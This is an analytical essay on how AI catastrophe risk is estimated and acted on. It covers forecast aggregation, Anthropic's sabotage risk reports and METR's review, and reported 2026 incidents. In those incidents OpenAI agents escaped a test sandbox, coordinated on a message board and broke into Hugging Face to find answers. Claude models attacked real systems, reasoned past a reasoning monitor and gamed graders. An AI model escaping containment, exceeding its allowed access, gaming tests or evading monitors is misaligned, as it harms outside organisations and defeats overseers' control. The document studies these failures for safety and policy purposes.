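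These results are evidence that the experts understood AI progress better than the superforecasters did. The experts had given the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters had, so it favours the experts by a likelihood ratio of 3.7. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65, but multiplying them is valid only if the results are independent. All four reflect the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models, so the combined ratio is probably much closer to 4 than to 65.

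Someone can be right about how quickly AI improves and wrong about whether it is dangerous. FRI found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so their accuracy so far is no reason to prefer the pessimists' or the optimists' estimates of catastrophe as a group.

Faster progress should still raise an estimate that was low partly because AGI seemed far away. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.225% overall and at 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. If they became certain that AGI would arrive by then, to be consistent they would have to raise their overall estimate about fourfold, to 1%. They might have reason to go higher if AGI came much earlier than 2070, because people would have less time to make it safe and there would be more years before 2100 in which something could go wrong. But having underestimated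 test scores isn't enough reason to move from 0.38% to Hubinger's 10%. That also requires a different view of what a very capable system would do.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence about which group's forecasts are more accurate. The experts gave a 99.65% chance of reaching 2030 without one, and the superforecasters gave 99.99%, so the likelihood ratio is very close to 1.

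### Combining estimates that differ by a factor of thousands

A government that asks five experts may get answers of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 30%. The median is 1%. The mean is

(0.01 + 0.1 + 1 + 5 + 30) / 5 ≈ 7.2%.

The geometric mean, which multiplies the five numbers and takes the fifth root, is

(0.01 × 0.1 × 1 × 5 × 30)^(1/5) ≈ 0.7%.

The mean of the five opinions is ten times their geometric mean. If a precaution is worth taking only when the risk is above 3%, the government would take it based on the mean but not based on either of the other averages.

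The mean depends heavily on the highest answer. Without the 30%, the mean falls to 1.5%. The geometric mean is sensitive to very low answers. If the lowest answer had been 0.0001% instead of 0.01%, the geometric mean would fall to 0.27%, while the mean would barely change. A single answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other four answers were. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are.

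The best way to combine the estimates depends on why the experts disagree. If each expert has a different theory of how AI will develop, exactly one theory is right, and all five are equally plausible, the overall probability is the mean of their estimates. Ord and colleagues averaged over the cases where an argument is sound and where it is flawed for the same reason. If all five experts share a theory and differ only because each has misjudged the numbers, by a factor as likely to be too high as too low, the geometric mean is a better guess.

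Field's clusters suggest that AI experts hold different theories, which favours taking some kind of mean of their estimates. But the theories may not be equally plausible, and five experts in a survey can share one theory. Someone who gives the theory of the expert who put the risk at 30% even a 1 in 20 chance of being right, and agrees that it implies that figure, should put the risk at 1.5% or more.

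In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median answer to the general question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, because some researchers gave very high figures. Journalists usually report the median. FRI found that medians of the tournament's forecasts were clearly more accurate than typical individuals on the resolved questions, but those questions were mostly about ordinary trends. For a decision with very large stakes, the full spread of answers is more useful than any average, because neither the median nor the mean shows that about a quarter of researchers in the latest survey round put the risk at 25% or more.

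### Whether these numbers should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from the records of similar drivers, and an astronomer can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from physics and observation. AI has no similar past cases and no accepted theory, so estimates rest on personal judgement, and in their view putting a number on a guess makes it look more scientific than it is. A forecaster's good record adds little support to such an estimate, because it comes from predicting fairly common events. They add that a government should justify restrictions on people with reasons that sceptics could accept, and that a guess does not meet this standard.

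The evidence on forecasting mostly supports their description of the numbers. Experts' estimates change with the wording of the question and differ from one another by factors of hundreds or more. Nobody has shown that people who are good at forecasting short-range questions are also good at forecasting extinction.

Their conclusion about policy is harder to defend, because a government can't avoid acting as if the probability had some value. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the risk is above 1%, a government that understands this and rejects the precaution is treating the risk as lower than 1%, even if no official writes down a number. Leaving that estimate unstated makes it harder for anyone to examine.

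Narayanan and Kapoor favor policies that fit a wide range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. This is sensible advice for choosing where to start. But if governments could adopt only such policies, they would have to reject any measure that is worthwhile only if the risk is substantial. Someone confident that the risk was negligible would reject the same measures.

Their stronger argument is that restrictions could increase the danger, for example by leaving powerful AI in the hands of a few companies. If so, a higher estimate of the risk might be a reason against a restriction. But judging whether a restriction would do more harm than good requires the same kind of guess, so uncertainty doesn't automatically favour either restricting AI or leaving it alone.

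### Policies that depend on who is right

How much the disagreement matters depends on what the policy costs. Suppose that a programme of independent safety tests would cost $100 billion over the century and remove 1% of the risk of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people. The programme would save about 170,000 lives in expectation, at $590,000 each, if the superforecasters' estimate of 2.13% is right, and 960,000, at about $100,000 each, if the experts' estimate of 12% is right. American agencies currently spend up to about $10 million to save a life, so the programme is worthwhile on either estimate.

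Now suppose that a long ban on developing more powerful AI would remove half the risk but cost $200 trillion in lost benefits. The ban would cost about $23 million per expected life saved by the superforecasters' estimate and $4 million by the experts', so it is worthwhile only if the experts are right. Both examples use invented costs and effects, and neither counts future generations, who would matter greatly if the catastrophe were extinction. Still, the case for a cheap measure generally depends less on whose estimate is right than the case for an expensive one does.

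Researchers' preferences follow this pattern. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 70% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more, although their estimates of the risk varied widely. They were divided over the speed of progress, where the possible losses are much larger: 35% preferred slower progress, 38% preferred faster progress, and 27% were content with the current speed. The tournament's superforecasters also thought AI deserved the largest share of any extra money or researchers devoted to existential risks, even though they put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%.

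American lawmakers have proposed policies of both kinds. California's governor signed a law in September 2026 that sets up a framework for independent organisations to check AI systems, the Los Angeles Times reports. Such checks could also catch ordinary faults and security holes, so they might be worth having even if extinction were almost impossible. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI until a federal regulator sets safety rules. The case for his bill depends much more on how large the risk is and whether other countries would continue the work.

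People can also agree on a probability and disagree about how much risk is acceptable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national security experts surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate in pursuing global leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from AI, supported the survey. Price's principle is that people should need less evidence before acting against a worse disaster. It applies here, but it doesn't determine how much benefit a country should give up for a given reduction in risk.

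A low estimate may also assume that people, including AI developers, will take precautions. Some participants in the tournament argued that the risk was low because governments would regulate AI effectively and nobody would give it control of critical systems. If a government then decided not to regulate because the estimate was low, one of the reasons for the low estimate would no longer hold. To account for this, the MIT researchers asked for separate estimates with and without new precautions.

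## How AI developers' judgements of low risk affected their precautions

AI developers choose their precautions partly by judging the risk from their own models, and they usually express that judgement in words. Anthropic called the risk of sabotage by its Claude models "very low" in October 2025 and February 2026. In August 2026 it raised a similar rating to "low". OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published no estimate of the danger that caught it out in July 2026, when its AI agents got out of a test and broke into another company's servers. (An agent is an AI model that can act by itself, for example by running programs.)

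### How Anthropic reached "very low but not negligible"

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". Anthropic used "sabotage" to mean a model tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. For example, a model that helps with safety research could distort the results so that staff trust a safeguard they shouldn't. The rating doesn't cover catastrophes that people cause by misusing a model.

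Anthropic listed eight ways sabotage could happen, such as hiding flaws in code or poisoning the data used to train later models. It then named the factors that make each one less likely and estimated how strong they were, according to a review by METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models.

Anthropic also based the rating on four general claims. It argued that its training methods are relatively unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals, that its tests had found no sign of such goals in Opus 4.6, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them. It added that Opus 4.6 was too limited at long-term planning and hidden reasoning to do much harm while it was being monitored.

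The evidence for the first claim came largely from experience. People had used earlier Claude models widely, and Anthropic thought it would have seen warning signs if any of them had been pursuing dangerous goals. Anthropic had also asked Claude Opus 4.5 to score its training tasks from 0 to 100 for how much they might encourage a model to seek power, and no task scored above 18. This screen is useful, but it can't catch problems that Opus 4.5 doesn't recognise.

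Anthropic accepted that none of the first three claims would be enough alone. The claims also depend on one another. If the third is false, the second provides little assurance, because a model that can hide its goals will pass the tests whether or not those goals are dangerous.

A rating of "very low" has no number attached. Like the lowest term on the IPCC's scale, it could cover probabilities of both 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, so nobody outside the company can compare it with an action threshold.

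The rating doesn't cover future models either. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) had used almost the same wording for the models of summer 2025. Evan Hubinger, one of the report's internal reviewers, later put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. Both judgements can be reasonable, because his estimate is mostly about models that nobody has built yet.

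It is hard to say what a rating permits. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) is part of a series the company plans to publish every three to six months under its safety policy. According to the AI commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that policy relies on flexibility and on making a "strong argument", and Anthropic can change it at any time, so outsiders mostly have to trust the company. In practice, a low rating supports a public case for continuing to use and sell a model. In the February report, Anthropic committed to making later reports more comprehensive if it became less confident that its model could not automate research, but that commitment does not require the company to stop using or selling the model.

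### METR's review of the February report

The February report also covered automated research, in which AI systems take over scientific work and might speed up the development of AI or weapons. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from this as very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the rating but found the evidence for it inadequate.

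Opus 4.6 scored too well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work for the tests to show its limits, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the survey could not distinguish staff who thought the chance was 40% from staff who thought it was one in a million.

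Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR objected and said in May that it expected Anthropic to correct the public version (METR, 2026). METR had seen only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on anyone. But questioning only the people who gave worrying answers can reduce the number of worrying answers and cannot increase it.

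The survey's wording may have had a similar effect. Staff could see from its title and opening that the company would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their own work. In a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. An error like theirs could also make a survey overstate a model's abilities.

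METR's other main objection was to Anthropic's argument that a model that can't fully automate research poses little risk of this kind. METR argued that progress could speed up enormously without full automation if AI systems ran all the experiments while people still chose the direction.

METR nevertheless accepted the judgement of "very low" risk because of other evidence. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field. This evidence doesn't depend on the survey, so it makes the conclusion much safer. Anthropic was probably right to release the model, but it had weaker evidence than METR had in April, because the months of public use came after the release.

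METR was not completely free to criticise Anthropic, because their agreement allowed the company to veto the review's publication. Anthropic let the review appear and removed nothing. METR wants future agreements to limit the company to removing sensitive information.

### OpenAI's tests from May to July 2026

OpenAI measures how well its models can attack computer systems before it decides what safeguards they need. It runs these tests in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and switches off some safeguards to see everything the model can do. In July 2026, agents taking one of these tests, ExploitGym, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers. The sequence of events below comes from a technical report OpenAI published in August.

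| Date | Signal | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Tests and training continue |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to agents taking ExploitGym | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | An internal service fails, and responders find that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI takes the service offline and tightens its controls |
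| 7 July | No new signal | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8–13 July | Agents reach the internet again and break into Hugging Face | None, because OpenAI hasn't noticed |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents | OpenAI stops the test and informs Hugging Face |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets such as passwords and keys. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

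The sighting in late May was the most important signal, because it showed that the isolation had already failed, but news of it apparently didn't reach the people who needed it. The responders of 27 June had also found that agents were leaving one another messages. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board, or understand its significance, when they fixed the weaknesses they had found in the system in early July. They restarted the tests two days later, and by the next day agents had found another way to communicate and another way out.

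Even a low estimate of the risk could have justified stopping on 27 June. Suppose, using invented figures, that a pause to investigate properly would have cost $1 million in delayed work and would have prevented a break-in at another company costing $100 million. The pause would then have been worthwhile if the probability of the break-in was above 1%. Someone who knew that agents had already reached the internet in May could hardly have put the chance of a repeat below 1%.

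OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Hindsight makes such signals stand out, as it did with the shuttle's seals, but the signals in May and June came from the same service as the later escape, so OpenAI could have connected them without knowing that the escape would follow.

### Whether OpenAI had estimated the risk at all

No published source gives a figure or rating for the chance that agents would escape a test and attack someone. The technical report says the controls reflected OpenAI's "understanding of the threat at the time" and balanced security against the agents' need for software, which suggests that OpenAI assumed the sandbox would hold.

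OpenAI had considered the risk that its agents would escape. On 1 July, a week before they got out again, the OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj gave a public talk on how the company builds its sandboxes. He warned that models might try to take control of a system "in an overzealous fashion" while trying to help, The Stack reports. His team had put great effort into the sandbox's barriers, but the agents got out through the internal service that OpenAI had connected to the sandbox so that they could download software. Anyone who had calculated the chance of escape from the strength of the barriers alone would have made an argument error by leaving out that route.

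There is also some evidence of a low estimate. Forsal.pl's *Model OpenAI przełamał zabezpieczenia* relays a Financial Times report in which an unnamed person connected to OpenAI blamed the incident on underestimating the model's abilities and on poor security preparation, amid a race to build the most capable system. The Stack quotes the same newspaper as saying OpenAI had been warned that its training approach could lead to such an incident. These accounts are anonymous and second-hand, and they don't show that anyone at OpenAI had judged how likely an escape was and weighed that against the drawbacks of stopping.

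OpenAI is therefore best described as having assumed containment, and it kept that assumption after its own staff had seen evidence against it. The Challenger case differs because managers there at least had a figure that Feynman could dispute.

OpenAI also found that its training and testing had made an escape more likely than its staff realised. Over one training run, agents increasingly probed the systems around them when their normal tools didn't work, and were sometimes rewarded for it. In testing, no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

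Many of the safeguards also shared a cause of failure. Agents in different tests used the same service and login details, so a weakness there affected them all. OpenAI's usual safeguards for commercial products were also off. In early experiments after the incident, the commercial product's normal instructions and surrounding software cut agents' tendency to attack such systems by more than 99%. OpenAI now says that each security goal needs several independent controls.

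### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible, and Anthropic began checking its own tests two days later. Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into real systems on three occasions. In each case, Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but an outside partner had mistakenly left the connection open when setting up the test.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to that of its fictional target. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts, then stopped when it worked out that they were real.

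The belief that the tests were offline delayed the discovery, because people who think a test is isolated have no reason to search its records for attacks on anything outside it. The office of U.S. Rep. Casar pointed out in a letter that the earliest incident then known, from April, had gone undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's announcement.

The same belief then limited the search. Anthropic says it first scanned only the roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, which left out another group that turned out to have had access too. Anthropic found that group in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, and discovered a fourth incident in it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January after trying and failing to abandon its task. Anthropic then scanned about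 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found nothing else as serious.

The first three incidents involved six test runs. If each of the 141,000 transcripts was one run, about 1 run in 23,500 was involved. A break-in would have looked very unlikely in any single test, but developers run so many tests that even this rate produces several break-ins.

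The January incident also weakens an argument behind the February rating of Opus 4.6. Anthropic had counted the lack of warning signs from its models as evidence of safety, but an early version of Opus 4.6 had already attacked real systems without anyone noticing. A lack of warning signs is good evidence only when monitoring would have caught a problem. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model behaves dangerously in real use. If monitoring would catch 90% of such models, finding nothing should lower the chance to about 0.5%, but if it would catch only 20%, the chance should fall only to about 4%. The incident doesn't refute the rating, because an early version can differ from the released model and Anthropic found no sign that any of the four models had goals beyond its task.

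Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the internet it could see was simulated. Anthropic later withdrew this explanation. When its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer evidence that the targets were real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue.

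That bias also affected the safeguards. A new monitoring system that reads the models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to treat the events as not real. Anthropic's other new monitors, which can block an action as it happens, did catch the behaviour. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of a problem this serious.

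### The change from "very low" to "low"

In its next risk report, in August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". A model is misaligned if it acts in ways that its developers or a reasonable person would not accept. Anthropic attributed the change to the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, but added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

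Raising a risk rating in case the argument behind it is wrong is close to what Ord and colleagues recommend. The change seems to have reflected new evidence as well as uncertainty, although The Next Web says it reflected only uncertainty. The incidents were new evidence about how well Anthropic could detect a misbehaving model, and the argument depends on detection. Without numbers, readers can't tell whether the allowance for error was a factor of two or of a thousand.

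In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk is low but finds several of the supporting claims weak. Anthropic argued that a seriously misaligned model would probably reveal its misalignment, and Zvi replies that the company did not notice its models attacking real websites until it went back and checked. He also objects that ruling out eight listed routes to disaster does not rule out unlisted ones. The trust that helps oversee Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the company's report but had not.

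The new rating had little visible effect on the pace of work. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was not slowing development broadly. It did not plan to release Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but Zvi notes that this could be because the model was built for specialised work. Anthropic would still use Model 2 internally, so keeping it from the public prevents customers from misusing it but does much less to reduce the risk of sabotage inside the company.

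### How far a break-in is evidence of catastrophic risk

These incidents involved unauthorised access to computers, which is serious and usually illegal, but none was a catastrophe or close to one. The ratings concern events that could contribute to deaths or losses on a vast scale, so a break-in does not by itself show that a developer was wrong to rate catastrophic risk as very low.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, sees the OpenAI incident as part of the trial and error of building such systems, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). He says the models' abilities also help people defend computers, and that a story about dangerously powerful technology suits a company that needs to raise money. Others were not surprised by the result, since OpenAI had turned off some safeguards and asked for advanced attacks. Nate Soares,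 who campaigns against building more capable AI, called the incident a "warning shot".

The incidents are most informative about the parts of a safety argument that apply to both ordinary and catastrophic failures, because an AI system with worse aims would have met the same defences. Developers who rate a risk as "low" usually assume that they can contain a model, notice when it misbehaves and stop it. At OpenAI, containment failed and staff who noticed did not stop the tests, while at Anthropic nobody noticed for months.

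They provide much less evidence about whether models have such aims. OpenAI's agents were trying to get the answers to a test, and Anthropic's were trying to complete an exercise. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to deceive automated graders by altering records of their work, but it found little evidence that they tried to deceive people. Deceiving graders is closer to the behaviour that makes researchers worry about catastrophe, but it is still far from secretly planning one.

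### Applying safeguards when a danger can't be ruled out

AI developers sometimes take precautions before they have definitive evidence that a model is dangerous. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the model as having "High" capability in biology, the level at which its rules call for extra safeguards before release. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* said that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI took the same approach to cyberattacks in February 2026, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*.

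Axios reports that in August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on its next model, Astra, because it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Critical is the highest level and calls for safeguards during development as well as before release. In September OpenAI decided that Astra had reached this level, as *Path to Astra* explains, and began a limited release with the model's most advanced cyber abilities restricted.

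If developers must add safeguards unless they can rule out a danger, uncertainty leads to more protection. Suppose the best available tests show only that the chance of a dangerous capability is below 10%. A developer following this rule would add safeguards, whereas one waiting for proof of danger would not. Price's argument about the shuttle launch supports this rule when a mistake would be disastrous and the safeguards impose a fairly small burden. That burden falls on people with legitimate work, such as biologists or security researchers, whose questions the model may refuse to answer.

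Anthropic applied a version of this rule to its own reporting. Before the February report, it had promised a full sabotage report for every new frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to rely on "difficult and subjective" judgements about whether each one had crossed a threshold. This makes particular sense when models have become too capable for the tests to measure and a company has to rely on the opinions of 16 employees instead.

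The rule still needs someone to decide when a danger has been ruled out, since no test can show that the risk is zero. Zvi thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have generally made good decisions about releases, but he expects that any leading developer whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way will rewrite the threshold. The rule also protects only the activities it covers. By July 2026, OpenAI had been treating new models as potentially dangerous in cybersecurity for five months, but the agents still escaped because they were in a test that required the safeguards to be off. OpenAI should have applied the same standard to the test's isolation, assuming that agents could escape until it had good evidence that they couldn't.

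### The pauses and changes that followed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and cut most of the research system's internet connections. By 25 July it had stopped training and using the model mainly responsible, which it had never intended to release, and models derived from it. In August it said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Near the end of the month, Axios reported that other work, including Astra's release, was still on hold. OpenAI also planned more independent layers of security, closer monitoring of its models' reasoning and a central team for responding to incidents.

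Containment failed again after these changes. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) reports that an agent in training got around the company's internet restrictions on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. This time OpenAI stopped the training run and then paused most other work in which its most capable models could use tools, a much faster response than in May and June.

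*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Anthropic's response. Anthropic halted cyber tests run by outside partners and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks. It also set conditions that partners must meet before testing a model without safeguards, and gave METR access to its transcripts and staff for an independent investigation lasting at least eight weeks.

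All these measures came after the break-ins, though many would have been practical earlier. Checking whether a test that should be offline can reach the internet takes little effort, as does sending every report of disallowed access to one person with the authority to stop the test. Neither precaution requires agreement on how likely a catastrophe is.

### Whether the law relies on the developer's estimate

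Current laws mostly let developers judge how large the risk is. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, applies to large developers whose models took more than a set amount of computing power to train, so a company can't avoid it by rating its own risk as very low. But each company assesses catastrophic risk by its own method, which it must publish and follow, and the law doesn't set a maximum acceptable level of risk.

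The European Union's AI Act also uses computing power to identify the models most likely to pose large-scale risks, and requires their developers to assess and reduce those risks. Regulators can demand information and evaluate a model themselves, so they don't have to accept the developer's rating. But they still depend on the developer for much of what they know about systems used only inside the company.

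In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up a way for the federal government to make its own assessment of the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before their release. This review would probably not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage.

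California's law covers models used internally, and requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from those models. The summaries can include only what the developer knows. An early version of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find out until August, so it could not have told California in February.
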